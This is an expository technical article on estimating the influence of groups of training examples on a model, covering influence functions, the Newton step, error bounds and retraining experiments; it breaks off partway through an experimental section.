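# Group influence: estimating how sets and semantic clusters of training data affect a model

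## Background: estimating the effect of one training example

Group influence is an estimate of how a machine-learning model would differ if it had been trained without a set of examples, such as every document from one website or every example on one theme. It is a branch of training data attribution, which tries to identify the training data that caused a given behaviour of a model. Methods for groups build on the influence function, an older tool for single examples. Statisticians designed that tool for small changes, and many of the problems with group methods come from using it for larger ones.

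The direct way to learn what some data contributed is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. The comparison is easy to interpret, but each set of examples requires its own training run, and $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets. Retraining can be impractical even for small models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) retrained small models 1,700 times per dataset, removing a different set of examples each time. They left one dataset out of that experiment because retraining so often would have taken too much compute, even though its model was a logistic regression with 600 input features and about 393,000 training examples. Another approach is to train on many random subsets and fit each example's contribution statistically. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say in *TRAK* that doing this accurately takes tens or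 even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

An influence function estimates an example's effect with a derivative instead of extra training runs. It calculates how fast the model starts to change as the example's weight in training begins to fall, then extrapolates linearly to weight zero.

### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta$ be the list of the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on training example $i$, a number that is large when the model predicts that example badly. The trained model is the minimiser of the summed loss plus a regulariser, a term that penalises large parameters:

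$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The gradient $g_k = \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives of example $k$'s loss, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective,

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta) + \lambda I,$$

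and it describes curvature: how sharply the objective rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. The target function $f(\theta)$ is the number whose change one wants to predict. Usually it is the loss on one test example, though for a language model it may be the log-probability of a particular completion.

Now give example $k$ the weight $1-t$, so that $t=0$ is the full training set and $t=1$ is the training set without $k$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta(t)$ the gradient of the reweighted objective is zero:

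$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(t)) + \lambda\,\hat\theta(t) - t\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta(t)) = 0.$$

Because this holds for every $t$, the derivative of the left side with respect to $t$ is zero too. With $H_t$ for the full objective's Hessian at $\hat\theta(t)$, that derivative is

$$\left[H_t - t\,\nabla^2 \ell_k(\hat\theta(t))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} - \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta(t)) = 0.$$

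At $t=0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes, which leaves $d\hat\theta/dt = H^{-1} g_k$. The chain rule turns this change in parameters into a change in the target:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(k) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_k \;\approx\; f(\hat\theta_{-k}) - f(\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-k}$ is the model retrained without $k$. So the influence is the gradient of the target, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the example's loss. If the target is a test loss, a positive influence marks a helpful example, since removing it makes the loss go up.

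We can check the formula by hand on the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The average minimises half the summed squared distance to the five numbers (with no regulariser). Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so $H = 5$, and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula therefore predicts that dropping the 10 moves the average by $-6/5 = -1.2$. The true move is $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The prediction has the right sign but is a fifth too small, because the formula divides by the curvature of five numbers when only four remain. The dropped number's curvature is the term that vanished at $t=0$. It is usually negligible for one example among many thousands, but may not be for a large group.

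Influence formulas differ in sign and scale between papers. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) average the loss, whereas the formula above sums it, and they define influence as the effect of raising an example's weight. Multiplying their quantity by $-1/n$ gives the removal effect.

Koh and Liang also interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points to the removal. If $g_k$ points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains, the parameters move a long way. They tested the formula without the inverse Hessian on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Every training 7 then appeared helpful for classifying a test 7, and every training 1 appeared harmful. The full formula identified many harmful 7s.

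Computing $H^{-1}$ explicitly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters, which is infeasible for a neural network. Influence estimates need only the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$, which can be solved for once per target without computing the full inverse. The dot product of this vector with each training example's gradient gives a score for that example, and summing these scores gives a score for any group.

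### From robust statistics to language models

Statisticians had the idea decades before machine learning adopted it. The jackknife estimates the variance of a statistic by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. In a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel replaced the deletion with an infinitesimal change in the observation's weight and called the result the infinitesimal jackknife. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) traces the method to 1947 work by von Mises. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the same derivative, but to find out how sensitive an estimator is to small changes in the data.

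Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, came closest to the modern question by asking how far a fitted regression moves when one observation is removed. Cook showed that an algebraic identity gives the exact answer from the full fit alone, without $n+1$ separate regressions. One of his examples relates US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 has the largest standardised error, but deleting it barely changes the estimate. Deleting 1951 moves the estimate most, to the edge of its 35% confidence region. Looking at errors alone would have missed 1951, because an influential observation is not necessarily an outlier.

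Koh and Liang applied the method to modern classifiers. In one test, they took the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed most of the children who had not been readmitted to hospital, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The trained model then misclassified many children. For one such child, the method estimated that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. The children's influence was not apparent from the model's learned coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

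Four records are few enough to read one by one. In their closing discussion, Koh and Liang raised the harder case of estimating the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients from one hospital. They left it open because their method depends on the model not changing too much.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the computation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using a factorised approximation of the curvature. The largest model in earlier work they knew of had 300 million. A few sequences had very large influence, but the total was spread over many. If thousands of documents each contribute a little to a behaviour, a list of the top twenty explains only a small part of it, which is a good reason to study the influence of groups. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so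 they probably missed some sequences more influential than the ones they report.

### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation requires that the objective has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the objective curves upward in every direction there. Logistic regression with a regulariser meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. A network with more parameters than training examples tends to have many minima that fit the data equally well, so the model trained without example $k$ depends on where training starts. The objective can be flat between such minima, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting, and $H$ may then have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the objective curves downward in some directions.

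Koh and Liang's remedy was damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. On a small convolutional network that had not converged, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The test was fairly easy, since they looked at the 100 most influential examples and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting over. The quality of the estimates varied much more in later experiments. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports Spearman rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.92, depending on the test example, and consistently poor estimates for networks trained without a regulariser. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) attributes some of the poor results to the retraining procedure usually used for comparison, which it argues is not valid for most applications of deep learning.

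Damping alone may also fail to make the Hessian safe to invert, because, as Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, point out, its negative eigenvalues are not necessarily small. The usual fix is to replace it with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G + \delta I$, where

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top R_i\, J_i.$$

Here $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $R_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ includes the curvature of the loss but not that of the network, as if the outputs were linear in the parameters. For common losses such as cross-entropy, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G + \delta I$ is positive definite and therefore invertible for any damping $\delta > 0$. The influence becomes $\nabla f^\top (G + \delta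 I)^{-1} g_k$.

This looks like a patch, and it raises the question of what the patched formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, answered with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not. With summed losses, the PBRF is

$$\theta(t) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; t\,\ell_k(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

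The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. It is the loss on example $i$ at the new outputs minus the value there of the tangent line drawn at the old outputs, so it is zero when the outputs have not moved and is never negative. The full objective raises the loss on example $k$ while keeping the training-set predictions and the parameters close to where they were. At $t=0$ its minimiser is $\theta^s$, so training need not have converged. The curvature of the objective at that point is $G + \delta I$, because the network's own curvature is multiplied by the slope of $D_i$, which is zero there. The damped Gauss-Newton formula, which only roughly approximates the effect of retraining, is therefore the exact first derivative of the PBRF.

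Bae and colleagues then split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them separate retraining from the PBRF: starting from the trained weights instead of fresh ones, staying close to those weights, and not having converged. The other two, the straight-line extrapolation and the inexact solution of the linear system, separate the PBRF from the estimate. Across classifiers, autoencoders and a small language model, the first three accounted for most of the difference. For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the "true" change in test loss were as follows.

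| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Pearson correlations, which compare values rather than ranks, were at least 0.81 for the PBRF on every network and at most 0.51 for either kind of retraining. The experiments deleted only 20 random examples per network, one at a time, so the individual figures in the two retraining columns are not very reliable. However, the difference between those columns and the last one is too large to be explained by the small sample.

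Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF serves as well as retraining for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But what a model would have done without certain data is a question about retraining, and the PBRF is a more local substitute. Grosse and colleagues, who rely on it, expect it to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and leave open how well it captures the phenomena they care about. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from linear extrapolation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data, which is a warning for estimating group influence. The PBRF formulation has nonetheless become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the response to the classical version's poor results, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on the same damped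 matrix.

### Measuring whether an estimate is right

Suppose one has predicted effects $p_1, \dots, p_m$ for $m$ groups and, from retraining, the actual effects $a_1, \dots, a_m$. Spearman correlation replaces both lists with their ranks and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means that the estimate puts the groups in the right order, which is all one needs to decide which data source matters most. R-squared asks whether the sizes are right:

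$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (a_j - p_j)^2}{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean actual effect. If every prediction were a tenth of the true change, the Spearman correlation would be a perfect 1, while R-squared would be only 0.19 (for actual effects that average zero). Some papers use the name for the squared Pearson correlation, which forgives a constant scaling error and would also be 1 here.

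The difference matters in practice because a method can often rank examples correctly even when it badly misestimates the size of their effects. TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, treats a network as approximately linear in its parameters. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this approximation introduces substantial error but still leaves highly influential examples distinguishable from uninfluential ones. The proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, so it is at best suggestive for large networks.

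Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a common benchmark. One draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, trains a model on each, and records the target function. The attribution method predicts the same values by adding up its scores. In terms of removal,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \notin S_j} \mathcal{I}_f(i)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

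where $\rho$ is Spearman correlation and $\hat\theta(S_j)$ is the model trained on $S_j$; one then averages over test examples. A stable figure takes 100 to 500 retrained models. On standard image and text networks, Park and colleagues found that estimators based on influence functions scored well below methods that learn from thousands of retrained models.

This score uses random subsets, which limits its value for evaluating estimates of group influence. A random half of a corpus contains about half of every source and theme, so the subsets differ only slightly in what they cover. A method could rank them well and still mispredict the effect of removing an entire theme.

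## Adding up individual influences, and the error this makes

The derivation for one example carries over to a group with hardly any change. Let $W$ be a set of $k$ training examples, and give every member the weight $1-t$, so that the whole group fades out together as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The derivative at $t=0$ is now $H^{-1}g_W$, where $g_W = \sum_{i \in W} g_i$ is the sum of the members' gradients. The influence of the group on a target function $f$ is therefore

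$$\mathcal{I}_f(W) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in W} g_i = \sum_{i \in W} \mathcal{I}_f(i).$$

The additive estimate follows from the definition of a group's influence function. At $t=0$ no member has lost any weight, so the same inverse Hessian multiplies every member's gradient, and that Hessian includes the curvature of all $n$ examples. An example's contribution to the sum therefore doesn't depend on which other examples are removed with it.

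Adding up the scores takes almost no extra computation once every example has one, but the result is inaccurate for redundant data. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of the only document that states some fact. Deleting one copy changes little, because the model can still learn the fact from the other, so each copy has a low influence. Deleting both removes the fact from the corpus, and the sum of the two low scores greatly underestimates the effect.

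Additivity also requires the target function to stay the same from one group to the next. Koh and colleagues point out an exception, the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed examples themselves. Its average over all groups of size $k$ estimates how much higher the loss is in leave-$k$-out cross-validation than in training. The gradient of this target is $g_W$, so the influence becomes

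$$g_W^\top H^{-1} g_W = \sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in W} g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j.$$

The terms with $i=j$ are each example's effect on its own loss, and the rest are effects on other members' losses. For a group of $k$ identical examples, the group's influence on its self-loss is $k^2$ times that of one example, but adding up the members' influences on their own losses gives only $k$ times. Each group therefore needs its own calculation of $H^{-1}g_W$.

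### The Newton step

For the average of five numbers, the influence estimate was $-1.2$ instead of $-1.5$ because it used the curvature of all five. The Newton step makes the same kind of estimate but uses the curvature of only the data that remain after the removal.

Consider the objective without the group. At the old parameters $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the full objective is zero, so the gradient of the remaining objective there is $-g_W$. Its Hessian is $H - H_W$, where $H_W = \sum_{i\in W}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the curvature that the group supplied. Newton's method replaces the remaining objective by the quadratic with this gradient and this Hessian, and jumps to the quadratic's minimum:

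$$\Delta\theta_{\text{Nt}} = (H - H_W)^{-1} g_W, \qquad \mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) = f(\hat\theta + \Delta\theta_{\text{Nt}}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

For the average, this gives $-6/4 = -1.5$, which is exactly right. If all the losses are quadratic, the remaining objective is also quadratic, and one step always reaches its minimum. With other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the step may stop short of the minimum or go past it. Still, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Pregibon observed in 1981 that a single step is remarkably accurate for logistic regression with one observation removed.

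The Newton step also evaluates the target at the new parameters, whereas influence uses a linear approximation to the target. If the target is linear in the parameters, as a linear model's prediction is, this approximation is exact and the two methods differ only in their Hessians.

The Newton step takes more computation than influence functions. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, while influence functions reuse the same one for every group. People therefore rarely use the Newton step at scale.

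### Five identical points

A model with one parameter $\theta$ is enough to show how far the sum can go wrong. The training set consists of five identical points with $x=1$ and $y=1$, the loss is half the squared error, and the regularisation strength is $\lambda=1$. The objective is

$$5\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2,$$

and its minimum is at $\hat\theta = 5/6$. Each point adds 1 to the curvature and so does the regulariser, which makes $H = 6$. The gradient of each point's loss is $5/6 - 1 = -1/6$. The influence of one point on $\theta$ is therefore $-1/36$, or about $-0.028$.

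Removing one point and refitting moves the parameter from 5/6 to 4/5, a change of $-0.033$, so the influence estimate is fairly close. Removing all five leaves only the regulariser, so the parameter drops to zero, a change of $-0.833$. The five influences sum to $-0.139$, one sixth of the actual change. The table shows the cases in between, along with a second sum, of the exact effects of removing each point alone.

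| Points removed | Sum of influences | Sum of exact single effects | Actual effect | Actual effect ÷ sum of influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.028 | −0.033 | −0.033 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.067 | −0.083 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.083 | −0.100 | −0.167 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.111 | −0.133 | −0.333 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.139 | −0.167 | −0.833 | 6 |

The Newton step matches the actual effect in every row, because the loss is quadratic. For all five points it divides the summed gradient, $-5/6$, by the remaining curvature of 1, whereas influence divides it by 6. The ratio between the two is

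$$\frac{1}{1 - 5/6} = 6,$$

where 5/6 is the group's share of the total curvature. A group that supplied 1% of the curvature would have a factor of about 1.01, and one that supplied half would have a factor of 2.

The error depends on how much similar data remains, so the sum is least reliable when the group holds most of the data of its kind. If the training set had 95 more copies of the same point, removing five of them would give a factor of $101/96$, or about 1.05, and the sum would be almost right. But a large training set doesn't reduce the error by itself. Suppose the model has a second parameter and we add a million examples that affect only that one. The five points are now a negligible fraction of the data, but they still supply 5/6 of the curvature in their own direction, and the factor is still 6.

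Regularisation also counts, since it is curvature that never leaves. With strength $\lambda$, the factor for removing all five points is $1 + 5/\lambda$, which is 2 at $\lambda=5$ and 51 at $\lambda=0.1$. (Raising $\lambda$ to get better estimates isn't really a remedy, because it changes the model under study.)

The second sum in the table is not much better than the first, although it contains no error about any single point. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) derive why from the exact formula for linear regression. Let $X_W$ hold the features of the removed examples, $r_W$ the model's predictions for them minus their labels, and $N = X^\top X$ the curvature of the full training set. For the prediction on a test point $x_{\text{test}}$, the actual effect is

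$$x_{\text{test}}^\top N^{-1} X_W^\top (I - M)^{-1} r_W, \qquad M = X_W N^{-1} X_W^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the members' leverages, where an example's leverage is the share of the curvature in its own direction that comes from the example itself. The off-diagonal entries measure how much pairs of members overlap. Expanding the inverse gives $I + M + M^2 + \dots$, and the influence estimate keeps only the $I$. Adding up exact individual effects amounts to keeping the diagonal of $M$ and setting the overlaps to zero, so it is right for examples with nothing in common but not for similar ones.

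For $c$ copies of one example with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always more than $c$, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1. Each of the five points has a leverage of 1/6 (counting the regulariser as part of the curvature), so the ratio is 25. This matches the table, where 0.833 is 25 times 0.033.

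Even when points overlap, the group effect can be smaller than the sum. Hu and colleagues also construct a regression in which removing either of two points alone raises a test prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one.

### Splitting the error into two parts

For losses that aren't quadratic, the Newton step is no longer exact, but Koh and colleagues use it to split the error of the influence estimate into the Newton error, $\mathcal{I}^*_f(W) - \mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W)$, and the Newton–influence gap, $\mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) - \mathcal{I}_f(W)$. Here $\mathcal{I}^*_f(W)$ is the actual effect.

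The Newton error arises because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move. The gap has two causes: removing the group also removes its contribution to the curvature, and the target may be a nonlinear function of the parameters. In the five-point example, the Newton error is zero and the gap accounts for all of the error. Koh and colleagues found that the Newton error was also small on most of their real datasets, even where the total error was large, so most of their theory concerns the gap.

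**Proposition 1** limits the Newton error:

$$\left|\mathcal{I}^*_f(W) - \mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W)\right| \le \frac{n k^2 C_f C_H C_\ell^2}{\mu^3}.$$

Here $C_\ell$ is the largest gradient norm of any training example, $C_H$ bounds how fast an example's Hessian changes with the parameters, $C_f$ bounds how fast the target changes, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the remaining objective. The proof first bounds the length of the Newton step by $kC_\ell/\mu$. The step would bring the gradient to zero if curvature were constant, but because curvature varies, a gradient of up to $nC_H/2$ times the squared step length may be left over. An objective with curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere can't have a small gradient far from its minimum, so the leftover gradient bounds the remaining distance to the minimum. For quadratic losses, $C_H$ is zero and the error vanishes.

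Koh and colleagues use $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$ in place of $\mu$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the training data's Hessian before the removal. But their proof applies this number to the objective after the removal, which may be much flatter. In the five-point example, $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$ is 6, which gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the length of the Newton step, but the true length is 0.833. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this problem by using the curvature of the remaining data. For convex losses, the bound always holds with $\mu=\lambda$, but $\lambda$ is usually tiny and the bound divides by its cube.

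Rubinstein and Hopkins show that in a logistic regression with the amount of regularisation that theory recommends for good predictions, a bound of this type grows in proportion to $n$, even though removing a fixed number of examples should matter less as the dataset grows. Their own theorem requires curvature only near the point that the Newton step reaches. Suppose the objective on the remaining data has a gradient of at most $C_h$ at that point, and curvature of at least $1/C_{\text{op}}$ throughout a ball around it with radius greater than $C_h C_{\text{op}}$. Then the objective has a minimum within $C_h C_{\text{op}}$ of the point, because beyond that distance it increases as you move outwards through the ball. If the objective is convex, that minimum is the retrained model.

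They then worked out both parts of the error for logistic regression with $d$ features drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter estimates scale as follows.

| Distance | Average over random groups | Worst group of size $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

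When there are many more features than removed examples, the influence estimate is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as far from the retrained model as the Newton step is, in both columns. This is the first quantitative explanation of the Newton step's advantage. But for the worst groups with $k$ much larger than $d$, both distances scale as $k^2/n^2$, so these rates don't establish that the Newton step is better. The analysis also assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. With a million examples, a group must have far fewer than a thousand, so the analysis doesn't cover removing a quarter of a dataset.

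### How large the gap can be

**Proposition 2** gives a formula for the Newton–influence gap. It depends on the matrix

$$D = (I - S)^{-1} - I, \qquad S = H^{-1/2} H_W H^{-1/2}.$$

Each eigenvalue $s$ of $S$ is the group's share of the total curvature in some direction, and the matching eigenvalue of $D$ is $s/(1-s)$. This is the five-point calculation again, carried out in every direction at once: a share of 5/6 gives an eigenvalue of 5, meaning that the correct change is the predicted change plus five times as much again. The full formula is

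$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) - \mathcal{I}_f(W) = \nabla f^\top H^{-1/2} D\, H^{-1/2} g_W + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_{\text{Nt}}^\top \nabla^2 f\,\Delta\theta_{\text{Nt}} + E_3.$$

The term with $D$ accounts for the curvature removed along with the group. The other two terms are nonzero only if the target is curved, and $E_3$ contains all the effects of the target's third derivative, with a bound proportional to $k^3/\mu^3$. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of the training data's Hessian without the regulariser. Since removing a group leaves the regulariser in place, no group's share of the curvature can exceed $\sigma_{\max}/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, so no eigenvalue of $D$ can exceed $\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$.

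The middle term explains an asymmetry that Koh and colleagues observed when the target was a test loss. For the convex losses they study, this term is never negative, whether removing the group raises or lowers the test loss. If removal raises the loss, the term adds to the effect, so the influence estimate tends to be too small. If removal lowers the loss, the term counteracts the effect, so the estimate may be too large.

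**Proposition 3** applies the formula to the self-loss, where the gradient of the target is the gradient of the group. Every term except $E_3$ then has a known sign. With $r = \sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, the result is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(W) \;\le\; \mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) - E_3 \;\le\; (1+r)\left(1+\tfrac{r}{2}\right)\mathcal{I}_f(W).$$

Koh and colleagues call this a cone constraint. When $E_3$ is small, and influence is plotted against the Newton estimate for many groups, all the points lie in a wedge between two lines through the origin. Influence therefore underestimates the self-loss, which explains a downward bias that earlier researchers found when using influence to approximate cross-validation. More regularisation narrows the wedge and brings the two estimates into agreement.

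The five-point example reaches the upper limit. Here $\sigma_{\max}=5$ and $\lambda=1$, so $r=5$ and the largest factor allowed is $6 \times 3.5 = 21$. The influence of the whole group on its own loss is $25/216$, or 0.116. That loss actually rises from 0.069 to 2.5, an increase of 2.431, which is exactly 21 times the influence.

**Proposition 4** concerns the prediction $\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}$ when the group consists of $k$ copies of one example $(x,y)$. It covers binary classifiers whose loss is a function $\phi$ of the label times the model's score, as in logistic regression. In that case

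$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) = \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(W)}{1 - k\,\phi''\, x^\top H^{-1} x},$$

where $\phi''$ is the second derivative of $\phi$ at the example. The quantity subtracted from 1 is the share of curvature that leaves with the copies. The factor lies between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, so there is a cone here too, and influence has the right sign and is never too large. With $y=1$, half the squared error is a loss of this kind, and the formula gives the factor $1/(1-5/6)=6$ from before. That again equals the upper limit, $1+5/1$.

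The upper limit is usually far less informative. Once the million examples that affect only the second parameter are added, $\sigma_{\max}$ is a million and the proposition allows a factor of up to 1,000,001, although the true factor for the five points is still 6. On the real datasets that Koh and colleagues used, $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$ was small, so the permitted cones were very wide. The correlations they measured were much stronger than cones that wide would guarantee.

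### Wrong order and wrong sign

The sum can rank groups in the wrong order because it underestimates some groups' influence by a larger factor than others', depending on how much similar data remains after each group is removed. If the factor were the same for every group, the ranking would be unaffected.

Adding a second parameter to the five-point example is enough to show this. Suppose 99 more examples affect only that parameter, each with a feature value of 1, so that the curvature in the new direction is 100 with the regulariser. One of these examples has a label 20 units above the model's prediction. The influence estimate for removing it is a change of $-20/100=-0.2$ in the second parameter, and the actual change is $-20/99$, or $-0.202$. For a test point whose prediction is the sum of the two parameters, the estimated effect of removing this example ($-0.2$) is larger than that of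 removing the five identical points together ($-0.139$), but the actual effect of removing the five points is about four times as large ($-0.833$ against $-0.202$).

Koh and colleagues built a synthetic dataset on the same principle. It has two features and four distinct points, one from each class on each axis, with each point repeated many times. The points' distances from the origin controlled both the influence of a point and how quickly its factor grew as more copies were removed. Koh and colleagues chose distances that made the factor large on one axis and small on the other. When they plotted influence against the Newton step, the groups fell along two lines, so a low influence didn't imply a small effect. Influence still had the correct sign throughout, which follows from Proposition 4 for copies of a single point.

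Groups of different examples don't even have that guarantee. For a linear prediction, Proposition 2 reduces to

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{Nt}}_f(W) = \mathcal{I}_f(W) + v_{\text{test}}^\top D\, v_W, \qquad v_{\text{test}} = H^{-1/2}x_{\text{test}}, \quad v_W = H^{-1/2}g_W.$$

If the group supplies most of the curvature in one direction and little in another, $D$ stretches the predicted change unevenly and so rotates it. A test point at right angles to the predicted change has an influence of zero, but the rotated change can still affect it strongly.

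We can get a sign error by moving the label of the unusual example to 20 units below its prediction. Removing this example now raises the second parameter by 0.202, and influence predicts 0.2. If the group is this example and the five identical points, the sum of influences on the test prediction is $0.2-0.139=+0.061$, but the actual effect is $0.202-0.833=-0.631$. The estimate for each parameter has the right sign, but their total has the wrong sign because influence badly underestimates only the effect of removing the identical points.

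To produce such errors in a classifier, Koh and colleagues drew 60 examples for each of two classes from 60-dimensional Gaussian distributions and used very weak regularisation ($\lambda=0.001$). They computed the parameter change for every pair of training examples by influence and by the Newton step, and kept the 120 pairs for which the two directions differed most. Then they solved for a test point that made the two estimates as close to uncorrelated as possible. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Because they chose both the pairs and the test point to make influence fail, the experiment shows that no general guarantee is possible, but not how common such failures are.

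*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that occurs without such a search. The researchers drew 1,000 points around a line with slope $-1$ and added a cluster of ten points far to the right and higher up. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and $-0.99$ without it. They then asked whether removing at most 1% of the data could make the slope negative. Neither the sum of influences nor the sum of exact single effects predicted a change of sign for any group of ten. Both sums therefore predicted that removing the cluster would lower the slope by at most 0.52, but it lowered the slope by 1.51.

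Statisticians call this problem masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. With nine of the ten outliers removed, a rough calculation from the centres of the two clouds of points still gives a slope of about $+0.14$, so a single outlier is enough to keep the slope positive. Huang and colleagues also prove a more extreme version for a regression through the origin with two outliers that are close together and far from all the other points. As the pair moves further away, the sum of the exact effects of removing each one alone tends to zero, while the effect of removing both tends to the difference between the slope set by the pair and the slope of the remaining data.

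## How well the sum predicts the removal of real groups

The failures described so far all come from artificial data. To test whether they also occur with real data, Koh and colleagues removed groups of examples from five real datasets and retrained a model without each group. They chose the groups to make the influence estimates as inaccurate as possible, but the estimates were still more accurate than the researchers had expected.

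### Removing 1,700 groups from a dataset

Every model was a logistic regression, or its multi-class version for the ten digits of MNIST. Cross-validation set the strength of the regulariser.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Whether a patient returns to hospital | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Whether an email is spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
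| Dogfish | Whether an image shows a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Which digit someone wrote | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Whether a chemical causes a disease, from a sentence about both | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

Koh and colleagues took 100 group sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, and built one group of each size in each of five ways:

- the examples closest to a random starting example on one randomly chosen feature
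- examples from a cluster with similar features
- examples from a cluster with similar loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset

That makes 500 groups, and the other 1,200 were chosen using influence scores. For each of six test examples (three random and the three with the highest loss), they drew 100 groups from the training examples with strongly positive influence on its loss and 100 from those with strongly negative influence. Removing examples together should change the model a lot when they all push it in the same direction. MNIST had slightly fewer groups because a single digit makes up only about a tenth of the data, too little for a group of 25%.

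They then compared the estimates with the actual effects on three target functions: a test prediction, a test loss and the self-loss.

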